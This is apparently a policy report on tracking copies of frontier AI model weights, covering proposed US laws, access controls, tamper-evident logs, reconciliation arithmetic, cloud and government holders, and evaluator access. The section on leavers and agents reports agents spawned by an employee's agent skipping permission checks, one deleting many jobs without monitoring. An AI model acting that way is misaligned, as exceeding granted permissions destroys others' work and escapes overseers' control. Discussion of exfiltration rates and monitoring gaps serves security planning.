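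Senator Mark Warner's bill S.5061, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would make the National Security Agency (NSA) another holder of frontier model weights. A company would have to give the agency access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before releasing it. After a week's notice to fix the violation, the company would face a penalty of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the guidance that follows NSA testing. The agency would run a test facility that other federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and outside researchers could also use.

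These provisions set no date by which the NSA must delete the weights and do not require it to tell the developer how many copies it has made. The bill would also set up a registry of publicly available models, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it would not record who holds them. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill would not require government approval, or even completed government tests, before a release. The White House's programme, which Executive Order 14409 created in June 2026, is voluntary and allows up to 30 days for testing.

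Other proposals cover weights in less depth. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for a report on the security of model weights and data centres. None of these federal proposals has become law. King & Spalding judged in July that Warner's proposal was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in January 2027, after which its supporters would have to introduce it again.

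| Rule | What the developer must record or report | Who sees it | Who checks it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Devices and locations storing unpublished weights | The developer, and probably the AI Office on request | The developer, sometimes outside reviewers, and the AI Office if it chooses | Voluntary; EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Ownership, possession and protection of weights | Commerce Department, in confidence | Commerce Department, with powers to inspect | Revoked January 2025 |
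| Export classification 4E091 | Transfers of weights abroad | Commerce Department, through licences | Commerce Department | Not enforced since May 2025 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Security practices and safety incidents | The public and state officials | State officials | In force; takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Security practices and any unauthorised access to weights | Commerce Department, and the public in part | Independent auditors | Bill |
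| S.5061 | Models available to the public | The public; the NSA also receives the weights | Justice Department enforces access for the NSA | Bill |

### The case for and against a government registry

A possession registry would be a list of holders that an outside authority keeps or can open. Its main advantage is that the authority could compare reports from two sides. A developer would report which organisations it had given copies to, and each organisation would report which copies it held. If the developer listed 12 locations and the holders listed 13, either somebody had made a mistake or there was a copy the developer didn't know about and might never find from its own inventory alone. The comparison would still miss copies that both sides concealed and copies held by thieves, who would not file reports.

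A registry would also help in an emergency. If hackers broke into a cloud company, officials could see at once which developers had weights there and warn them all, whereas each developer knows only where its own weights are. The record would still be available if a developer went bankrupt and its engineers left before anyone asked them which former customers still had the files.

The most serious objection is that the registry would become a target. RAND's argument about the weakest copy applies even more strongly to a list of every developer's copies. An intruder who stole a detailed registry could compare sites across the country and choose the least protected. Governments have had comparable records stolen before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to incident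 reports to officials with a specific need to know, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

Developers may also fear how the government would use the list. It would reveal unreleased models and commercial relationships, and officials could use it to pressure particular holders. The events of June lend this worry some support. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, and a senior Commerce official told Congress that the original directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Bove recounts that earlier in the year the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

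Governments also hold copies, and these would be hard to register. If S.5061 passed, the NSA would have weights from every major American developer, and it would have security reasons to keep its copies off any list that other agencies could read. A registry without them would miss copies at some of the sites that foreign intelligence services most want to reach.

These objections are much stronger against a full inventory than against a short list of holders. Each entry in a short list could contain only the organisation's name, the model version, the date it received the weights and an emergency contact. Addresses, network details and key identifiers would stay with the developer, where an inspector could examine them on site. A thief who stole the list would learn which organisations had frontier weights, which is already public for the largest cloud companies, but not which building or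 server to attack. Officials could still compare the developer's report with the holder's and warn the right people after a break-in.

The developer could also file a cryptographic hash of its full inventory every month. An inspector who later opened the inventory could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the record since the filing date. The hash would not show whether the record was accurate to begin with.

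## Keeping the inventory inside the developer

An inventory's accuracy depends on what the developer's staff and software do day to day. Most of the ways it can go wrong don't involve theft. For example, a computing job may crash halfway through, or the engineer responsible for a copy may take another position.

### From training to the serving cluster

When the hypothetical developer finishes training release 3.1, a program compresses the final checkpoint to 8 bits per weight and writes 1 TB of files to the main store. The program should log the time, the job number, the disk, and the hashes of the new version and its parent. If it crashes after writing the files but before logging them, then restarts on another machine, the first set stays on its disk without a log entry.

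A person or program must then register the copy. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells developers to maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets, with tools to track them and control versions. A RAND list of security controls includes a central inventory of "production" models. That term excludes checkpoints and research copies, which are among the less protected copies an attacker would look for first.

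Registering a copy before it exists is safer. If the storage system won't write weights without an inventory number, a hurried engineer can't postpone registration. Anthropic described a related control in its February 2026 risk report. Its cloud storage policies block anyone from writing weights outside its security perimeter, though they don't prevent extra copies inside it.

An engineer who wants to move release 3.1 from the main store to serving cluster 7 needs permission. In the process Anthropic described in May 2025, the employee authenticates with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person approves the request at the time, and the permission expires automatically. RAND recommends stricter rules for complete copies from SL3 upwards. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each case and fix the number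 of copies in advance.

The log of this step should record the names, the reason, the number of copies and the expiry time. Even a correct log can be of little use. An approver who gets forty requests a day may stop reading them, and an engineer with permission for one copy can make three unnoticed if nobody compares the permission with what was done. Staff may also be able to bypass the rule, for example through a "force submit" option or a route to the files that skips the approval software. In the same 2025 account, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work.

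Both ends should log the transfer. The main store records what it sent and where, and cluster 7 recomputes the hash and records what arrived. If only the store has a record, the copy may have gone to the wrong place or never left. Large transfers often pass through an intermediate server, and an interrupted transfer may leave a full set of files there even after a second attempt succeeds. The logs at the two ends would not reveal these leftover files, because they would still match once the expected copy arrived.

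### Reading the weights and running the model

Once release 3.1 is in service, every customer can run it, but only a person who can read its weights can make a copy. At SL3, RAND would allow even authorised staff to work with weights only through one of three kinds of restricted interface:

- The security team approves a small set of functions. Researchers can fine-tune a model, for example, with one function that passes inputs through it and another that passes corrections back.
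- Researchers run any code they like on a server that limits how much data can leave it.
- Researchers work freely on a computer with no network connection, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

The first kind is harder to design than it looks. Even if a function returns only one weight, a researcher could call it a trillion times and have the whole model. RAND also noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings fits none of the three designs, because it gives full access to the weights. A log might record that work as a "debugging session" whether the engineer looked at one layer or saved all the weights.

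The second kind limits how much data each researcher can take out, so that stealing the model would be slow. RAND suggested a quota of 1 GB of output a month for each approved researcher, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. It advised developers to assume that a thief would take a 4-bit version, which for release 3.1 is 500 GB. One dishonest researcher would need 500 months, or nearly 42 years, to take it out, and fifty working together would need ten months. RAND also recommended treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, because part of a model may be dangerous by itself. At a tenth of the size, fifty researchers would need one month and one researcher would need a little over four years.

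RAND's other, far stricter example would keep total output below 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. For release 3.1, that is 5 GB for the entire company, which five researchers would use up in a month. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive.

The experts also disagreed about whether the number of people with access should fall to the low tens, a dispute RAND thought restricted interfaces could ease. Its SL3 benchmark sets a separate limit for each kind of access: up to 100 people may run their own code with limited output, up to 50 may work with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

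Whether this would satisfy the experts who wanted the deep cut depends on how well the interfaces work. If the output limit holds, the 100 cannot take the weights and do not really count as readers. If it fails, as many as 170 people at the developer may be able to take a model. For the inventory, the limit of 20 matters most, because only those people should ever cause a new entry, and a security team can realistically review everything 20 people do.

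Anthropic's security standard does not promise to stop insiders who can read the weights. Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. This includes everyone who can read the weights, regardless of skill. Until May 2025 the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2023), version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The February 2026 report kept this exclusion. The two-person rule makes theft by these insiders harder, but the company says that defending against them reliably would take more investment than it has made so far.

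### Leavers, contractors, personal devices and AI agents

At SL3 nobody has persistent access, so a departing employee's permission lapses even if the personnel department forgets to tell the security team. Inventory entries, however, stay in place and have to be reassigned. If the engineer who answers for the copy in cluster 7 resigns, the deputy has to sign for it. The exit interview is the last easy chance to ask about copies that were never recorded.

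Some departing employees take files with them. In 2024, US prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, accusing him of uploading more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account. They said he avoided immediate detection by pasting the files' contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDFs. That method wouldn't work for terabytes of weights. But the 4-bit version of release 3.1 would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and the developer could not search for it once it was on a personal device.

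RAND's security levels from SL2 upwards require weights to stay on servers and never go on laptops. Anthropic lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems that contain weights, and it allows only approved software to run on employees' devices. These two controls keep out personal laptops, but they don't stop an employee who has an approved machine and valid permission.

Contractors seldom need weights, and RAND's SL3 gives no third-party service access to them. But contractors can still gain unauthorized use of models. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for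 about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, so an inventory of copies would have remained correct throughout.

AI agents now do much of the work that creates copies, so a record that names only an employee may not show which program acted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted many jobs. Neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents were monitored, and Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

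An agent that copied something would have been harder to notice, since nobody's work would have gone missing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the permission checks from being skipped. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's statement that monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" within such clusters.

### What developers publish

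Anthropic's public account describes the types of control in fairly close detail but gives almost no quantities. The February 2026 report lists ten controls. Besides those already described, they include hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, central monitoring for unusual behaviour and a cap on the rate at which data can leave sensitive systems. In 2025 Anthropic called that cap preliminary and hoped eventually to make it so low that a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before being detected. The list gives neither the rate nor the number of people who can request access to weights. An appendix surveys the company's models but groups many of them into categories, such as internal models and fine-tuned ones, and does not count copies. ai.rud.is found that in the August report Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

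Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development. The company plans to have AI search those records for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The roadmap also describes a prototype that checks whether the output of a running service came from a particular set of weights. A developer could use such a tool to test whether a cluster is running the version listed in its inventory entry. Anthropic is less sure about isolated networks. In May it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, without matching physical security, to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to isolate some systems that serve models soon.

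OpenAI described its arrangements in a June 2024 post about securing research infrastructure. Access to stored weights went through an internal service that could require several approvers and set an expiry date, and the research network allowed outgoing traffic only to destinations on an approved list. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set out a series of security levels that began with locking down stored checkpoints and went on to restrict individuals' access to raw weights. Later versions refer to RAND's levels instead. Neither company's document gave the number of people with access or the number of copies.

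METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that smaller developers may copy, is no more specific. The AI evaluation organisation wrote it for a hypothetical company, and it calls for "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights". A developer could meet that wording while giving any number of people access, so long as it monitored them.

Developers have a good reason to withhold some of this information. A thief who knew the exact bandwidth limit could copy the weights slowly enough to stay under it. It is harder to see how a thief would benefit from knowing the date of the last full count, or the share of differences that the developer explained.

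### Logs that reveal later edits

The inventory gives the current state, and the log gives the events that produced it. Anyone who can edit the log can hide a copy, so from SL2 upwards RAND wants every sensitive interaction recorded in a system that allows writing but not editing. One way to make edits visible is to chain the entries together with hashes. If *e*ₙ is the text of entry *n* and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, the system stores with each entry the value

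*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Each value depends on the one before it. Suppose entry 500 records the transfer to cluster 7 and someone later changes the destination. The value stored with entry 500 no longer matches, and correcting it changes the value for entry 501, and so on to the end of the log. A dishonest administrator with full control could recompute all of these values in seconds. The developer must therefore regularly send the latest value to someone the administrator does not control, such as an auditor. The administrator then cannot change or remove any entry logged before that point without producing a mismatch.

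The hash chain protects whatever went into the log, including mistakes and lies, but it can't reveal an event that nobody logged. The agents that deleted the jobs left a gap of this kind.

A fault can also disable a control and its log together. For eleven months, according to ai.rud.is, one setting switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for traffic from about 50,000 contractors. It also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so the company had to search stored conversations for misuse.

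The best protection against missing entries is to have several systems log independently. A program that copies weights may fail to record the copy, but a 1 TB transfer will still show up in the network's traffic figures and in the free space on the destination disk. Comparing these figures with the log every day takes little work. The comparison is unreliable for small fragments and for copies within one machine.

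### Balancing the count

Reconciliation starts with a sum. Over any period,

expected copies = opening count + created + received − sent − deleted.

Nuclear plants do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, and inspectors call the difference between the result and the measured stock "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal at a large plant because instruments cannot measure tonnes of material perfectly. Copies of a model are counted in whole numbers, so the difference should be zero once everyone uses the same counting rule.

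Suppose the developer starts March with 416 copies, counting each version in each controlled location as one copy. During the month it creates 30, gets one back from an evaluator, sends out two and deletes 25. It should then have 420. If it counts again and finds 421, it needs to explain the extra copy.

Sending a file leaves the original in place, unlike shipping nuclear material, so the developer has to log the creation of a second copy before it logs the transfer. Otherwise, each transfer will make the expected count one too low. An unrecorded copy and an entry for a copy that doesn't exist also cancel out, so the difference between the expected and actual counts can be smaller than the number of errors, or even zero. Staff therefore need to match each copy to its own entry.

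The developer should check the inventory against its disks in both directions. Looking for each copy listed in the inventory exposes false entries, such as those for the bar-coded disks that Los Alamos searched for in 2004, which had never existed. Searching the disks and checking that each copy found has an entry exposes unrecorded copies. The people who search the disks should not have the inventory in front of them, because they would tend to look where it lists copies.

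### How quickly an inventory drifts

A developer can use a simple model to estimate how many unrecorded copies to expect between scans of its systems. Suppose that staff and software at a larger developer make *L* copies a day that need an inventory entry, and that a share *p* of those copies goes unrecorded. The developer scans its systems every *T* days, and each scan finds any given unrecorded copy with probability *d*. Staff then register or delete the copies found.

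Let *B* be the backlog of unrecorded copies just before a scan. The scan leaves (1 − *d*)*B*, and *LpT* new ones appear before the next. The backlog is steady when

*B* = (1 − *d*)*B* + *LpT*, which gives *B* = *LpT*/*d*.

If a developer makes 200 copies a day, fails to record 1 per cent of them, and runs a scan every 30 days that finds 80 per cent of unrecorded copies, the backlog of unrecorded copies levels off at 200 × 0.01 × 30 / 0.8 = 75 just before each scan and 15 just after. If the inventory starts out complete, the backlog is 60 before the first scan, 72 before the second and 74 before the third. An unrecorded copy goes undetected for 22.5 days on average.

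| Change to the example | Backlog just before a scan |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| Scans find every copy (*d* = 1) | 60 |
| Scans find only 40 per cent | 150 |
| A scan every week | 17.5 |
| One copy in 1,000 goes unrecorded | 7.5 |

Making each scan perfect would barely help this developer, because most of the backlog of unrecorded copies has appeared since the last scan. Scanning more often would help a good deal. Preventing unrecorded copies would help most, and would leave staff less to investigate. The storage system could do this by requiring an inventory number for each copy.

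The developer can count *L* from its logs but has to estimate *d*. It could hide some harmless test files that look like weights and see how many a scan finds. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included fake model weights as bait for intruders, and similar files would work here. If a scan finds 16 out of 20, the best estimate of *d* is 0.8, but the result is consistent with anything from about 0.6 to 0.9. The backlog could therefore be between about 67 and 100.

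The model's weakest assumption is that every unrecorded copy has the same chance of detection. A scan will probably miss the same copies each time, such as files on an unplugged disk, in a forgotten cloud account or on somebody's own drive. For those copies *d* is zero, and the formula has no steady state. If the scan cannot detect 5 per cent of the unrecorded copies in the example, they accumulate at about 37 a year. After two years there would be 73 of them, as many as the whole visible backlog, and the scan reports would not show the increase.

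A count at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland (USAMRIID) shows how large such a backlog can become. In February 2009 the laboratory suspended most of its research on dangerous pathogens after a spot check found more vials of a virus in a box than the laboratory's database listed. Staff spent about four months going through the freezers and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in the database, about one in eight of the collection. Many were working stocks that scientists had left behind when they retired or moved on, and some dated from the Korean War.

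Model weights are more like pathogens than plutonium. A scientist can grow a new vial from an old one just as an engineer can copy a file, so the stock grows through ordinary work. A thief can also take a little from a vial without changing the count. USAMRIID controlled who could enter its laboratories, but this did not stop surplus stock from building up for decades without a full count.

The comparison has limits. It rests on one laboratory, whose staff had to search by hand, whereas a developer can scan its disks every night without stopping work. But a developer's staff can make more copies in a week than a scientist can grow in years.

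### Retired models

When a better model replaces release 3.1, the developer takes the old release out of service, deletes it from cluster 7 and keeps one copy in an archive with a backup. The log should show when the service stopped, which disks the software erased, where the archived copies are and which key unlocks them. The most likely mistake is closing the entry for cluster 7 when the service stops. Its 600 replicas each had a disk cache, and if the deletion fails on one disk in 200, three complete sets of weights remain with no open entry in the log. Proving to an outsider that every copy is gone is even harder.

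Some developers now intend never to delete certain models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models for research and the possibility that models have interests. The list in Anthropic's February 2026 report had 19 entries going back to Claude 1. If Anthropic kept one archived copy and one backup of each, the promise would already cover 38 copies.

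Disks wear out, so staff who keep a copy for decades must move the files to new disks and erase the old ones. If they do this every five years for 30 years, each of the 38 copies goes through six moves, which makes 228 new copies and 228 deletions to log. The person responsible will change several times. Someone must also look after the encryption key for the whole period, because if nobody can unlock a file, the developer has broken its promise to keep a usable copy and the inventory entry is in effect false.

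The European code's exemption for models that a downloadable one has surpassed covers most of this record-keeping. But powerful models that a developer used only internally may stay ahead of anything public for some time. Their archive should be offline and open to very few people. Staff should still take the files out at fixed intervals and recompute their hashes, since a disk can fail without anyone noticing.

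## Copies held by cloud companies, governments and customers on their own hardware

When another organisation runs a model on its own machines, the developer's inventory depends on what that organisation reports. A cloud company will usually cooperate because it wants to keep selling the model, but a government may have good reasons to tell the developer nothing.

### What cloud partners hold

A customer who uses a model through a cloud company can't tell whose machines hold the weights. The cloud company may have files that its staff could read and copy, or encrypted files that it can run but not read. Or it may only sell access and pass each request to the developer's service, which may itself run on servers rented from a cloud company. The company that rents out those servers also holds a copy, because the weights are on its disks, even though the developer's staff control the software.

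In an October 2023 statement for the UK's AI safety summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its "most powerful AI models" to anyone except Microsoft. This covered models that customers were already using, although VentureBeat made it look like a promise about unreleased models by combining it with a separate sentence about protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The statement is now out of date because OpenAI has taken on other cloud partners and, in 2025, delivered weights to a US government laboratory.

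Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google each owned at least 10 per cent of the company in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing. Google also develops a rival model, Gemini, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to care whether Google's engineers could read Claude's weights or only run them.

The clearest evidence about who handles Claude outside Anthropic comes from its military work. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) reports that any update to Claude in the US Defense Department's systems needed approval from both the government and a cloud provider, apparently Amazon. The provider therefore did more than sell access to Claude. But a company can control which model runs on its machines without being able to read the weights, so the approval rule doesn't show whether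 the provider could have made a usable copy.

A customer can also have its own instance of a model without holding the weights. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, set up a separate instance of ChatGPT in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to its *SandiaAI chat*. The weights are on Microsoft's machines, so an inventory should list Microsoft as the holder and Sandia as a user.

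Google also sells Gemini on servers that it installs in customers' buildings. If Google still owns the servers, it is formally the holder of this copy of the weights, but the customer controls physical access. The inventory entry should name both, since either could lose the copy.

### How a partner's copies outrun the developer's list

Cloud storage systems copy files automatically so a failed disk or a flooded building doesn't destroy a customer's data. Suppose the hypothetical developer sends release 3.1 to a new cloud partner and counts one copy for each location that has it.

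| Day | Event | Partner locations on the developer's list | Partner locations with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer delivers the files to the partner's main site | 1 | 1 |
| 1, an hour later | Storage software copies them to a second region | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | The first weekly backup goes to a subcontractor's vault | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | Demand rises and the partner opens a serving cluster in a third region | 1 | 4 |
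| 30 | The partner's monthly report lists the main site and the new cluster | 2 | 4 |
| 90 | Release 3.2 arrives, and the partner deletes 3.1 from both listed sites | 0 | 2 |
| 449 | The last backup expires | 0 | 1 |

In this example, the partner's staff honestly report the copies they know about, but the software makes others under settings that an administrator chose long ago for every customer's files. The deletion on day 90 doesn't reach the second region because many storage systems deliberately don't pass deletions on, so that an intruder who erases the main site doesn't also erase the spare copy. That copy has no expiry date and could outlast the contract. If the developer had signed the EU's code of practice, its registry of devices and locations would have been wrong from the first hour.

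The developer would do better to ask a large partner for its replication settings than for a notice of every new copy, because there would be more notices than anyone could read. Each setting specifies a source and a destination, and there are far fewer settings than copies. The partner could keep the weights in a separate storage account, turn off the default replication settings there, and ask the developer before adding a new setting. The developer would then know everywhere the software could have put a copy, which it needs to know when it asks for deletion. It still wouldn't know about copies an administrator made by hand.

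### What the contract has to settle

Whether the partner in the example broke a promise depends on what the two companies agreed to. For release 3.1, they might agree on these terms.

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Regions | Only named data centres may store or run the model |
| Subcontractors | The developer approves each one, which accepts the same duties in writing |
| Replicas and backups | A maximum number of serving replicas, a list of replication settings and a 30-day limit on backups |
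| Audit | A full count twice a year, in front of the developer's staff or an agreed auditor |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of the first suspicion |
| End of the deal | Deletion at every location within 30 days, with disk-level evidence |
| Afterwards | Audit rights that last longer than any backup, and a permanent duty to report copies found later |

Audit is likely to be the hardest of these to negotiate. A data centre serves many customers, and its owner won't want one of them inspecting machines that the others use. Cloud companies usually offer an independent auditor's report instead. OpenAI cited one kind, SOC 2 Type 2, in its 2023 statement as evidence of its own security. The auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months but doesn't have to count model files, so a developer that accepts such a report still needs a separate right to a count.

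Other deadlines depend on the notice period. If the contract gives the partner 30 days to report a theft, and the developer then takes the five days that the EU code allows, regulators might not learn of the theft until 35 days after the partner did, even though neither company missed its deadline.

Subcontractors are a problem because a contract binds only those who sign it. If the backup company in the example has an agreement only with the cloud partner, the developer can't directly demand a count or a deletion from it. The audit right can also expire before the copy is deleted. If the deal ended on day 90 and the audit right lasted six months, the subcontractor would still have a copy for about six months after the right expired.

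A developer needs its partner to delete the weights. Contracts for confidential documents commonly require their return, but the developer already has the weights, and a partner that sends them back may still have a copy. If the partner breaks a promise to delete them, the developer can sue for damages or ask a court to order deletion, but it first has to find out that a copy remains.

### The delivery to Los Alamos

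In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers from Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. That May, OpenAI representatives arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of a model called o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, whose reporter visited the laboratory in January 2026. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network.

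Delivering model weights by hand on drives is easier to record than sending them over a network. Both sides can note each drive's serial number, who carried it and who signed for it, and no copy is left on a server in between. But the drives hold copies too. If a delivery team brings two drives in case one fails and installs the model from the first, the site has three copies on disk until somebody erases or destroys the drives.

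The weights also reached Venado before it joined the classified network. Vox reports that researchers first used the system for many kinds of science, and that the laboratory moved it to the secure network in August for weapons research. This affected OpenAI's inventory even though the files didn't have to move. Storage that has been on a classified network normally can't go back to a company, so OpenAI could then realistically hope only for on-site destruction and a certificate confirming it.

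A delivery record also can't show how many sets of weights are in use. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips. If a model needed 16 of them, the machine could hold 160 sets in memory at once, and the developer's record would still show one delivery. The laboratory's administrators decide how many to load.

The copy may also move to another machine. A supercomputer now lasts about three to five years, according to Vox, and the laboratory planned to start up two more in the summer of 2026. Researchers who rely on a model will probably want it on the next machine. An agreement for a delivery like this should cover moves between machines within the same site and disposal of the old disks.

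Other developers have made similar arrangements. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks and at the national laboratories.

### What a developer loses sight of

A legal dispute in 2026 produced unusually detailed evidence of what a developer can do after such a delivery. It arose when the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department argued partly that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

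Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not do this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic gave a model to the department or a main contractor, its part in the deployment ended, and it could not access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users asked it. One safeguard gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the safeguard could not block anything. Anthropic also could not patch a deployed model. It had to train a complete replacement, which the department and the cloud providers tested before use. Anthropic's ban on the two uses was purely contractual.

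The evidence for these deployments is strong, even though it came from Anthropic's own executives and the company had an obvious interest in playing down its control. The government had just as strong an interest in contradicting them, yet by August it had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The evidence doesn't show what other developers can do or what Anthropic can see in a commercial cloud.

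The case was about control, but the same lack of access would prevent Anthropic from counting copies. If an administrator loaded Claude on a second cluster or saved the files to another disk, the company would have no technical way to find out.

A developer in this position has to ask people what is happening, and asking can create distrust. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the episode as a reason for distrust, writing that it "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive,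 Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the use. If the contract provides for a routine count, the developer can ask about its copies without appearing to question an operation.

The department's break with Anthropic also shows how uncertain deletion can be. In early March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The order also covered contractors' work for the department. Anthropic offered to supply its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, until the department had moved to another supplier. But without access to the systems, Anthropic could not have checked for itself that the weights were gone. An administrator can remove a product by switching off the service while leaving its files on disk. Cloud companies also had reason to keep their copies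 for other buyers. Space War reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded the company could still offer Claude to customers other than the department.

### Who should control the copy

A military customer has reason to want full control of a model, because a supplier that can switch it off could do so in the middle of an operation, as could a hacker who has broken into the supplier's systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic denied ever seeking an approval role.

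Foreign governments also worry about losing access, because an American developer must obey US government orders. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, when the US imposed export controls. A government with the weights on its own hardware could have kept using the models.

Developers also have good reasons to want to recall and audit copies. They can't fix a dangerous fault in a copy they can't reach, and nothing technical stops a customer from ignoring the agreed limits. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where an error could kill civilians or American troops. A customer's control of its copy also doesn't protect other people if the copy is stolen. The developer may not hear of the theft, and the thief could use the model against anyone.

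Better security can make this conflict worse. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running trained models at the highest of RAND's five security levels. They would have limited connections, fixed software and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security work and says they can be built with existing technology. Weights should be much harder to steal from such a site, but its isolation would also prevent a developer from counting copies there remotely.

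American law may now discourage developers from building a recall mechanism into models for defence customers. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department of War's exclusion of Claude, under a different statute from the one in the California case. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority read the law to cover the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product to deny its function. A remote off switch, or encryption keys that stopped working unless the developer renewed them, would seem to fit that description better than anything Anthropic actually had. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, not at a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC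 v. United States Department of War*.

An audit interferes less with a customer's independence than a recall does, because counting copies needn't reveal how they are used. At a military site, even the number might be secret, since it would hint at the site's computing power. But staff with security clearances could witness the count and tell the developer only whether it matched the agreed limit. The department had already granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

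The best time for such a check is when a new model arrives, because a customer that wants the new version has a reason to let a witness watch the destruction of the old drives first. The majority in Washington dismissed Anthropic's lack of a kill switch partly because the department could not keep using systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions trained by Anthropic. The developer loses this leverage when the customer is leaving for a competitor, as the department was in March, so the parties should choose the witness and the method of destruction in the original contract, while both still want the deal.

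## Copies lent to evaluators, researchers and early customers

Developers sometimes let outsiders work with a model for a limited time and a stated purpose, such as testing it for dangerous abilities. If the outsiders receive the weights, the developer has lent them a copy and will later need evidence that they deleted it. Most testers use the model without receiving its weights, so they have no copy to delete.

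### What outside testers receive

The best-known outside testers are two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and two private organisations, METR and Apollo Research. None of the four is publicly known to hold the weights of a closed frontier model.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that developers often restrict evaluators to "black-box" access, which lets them send requests and read the answers but not see inside the model. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. METR had to rely on OpenAI's word that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

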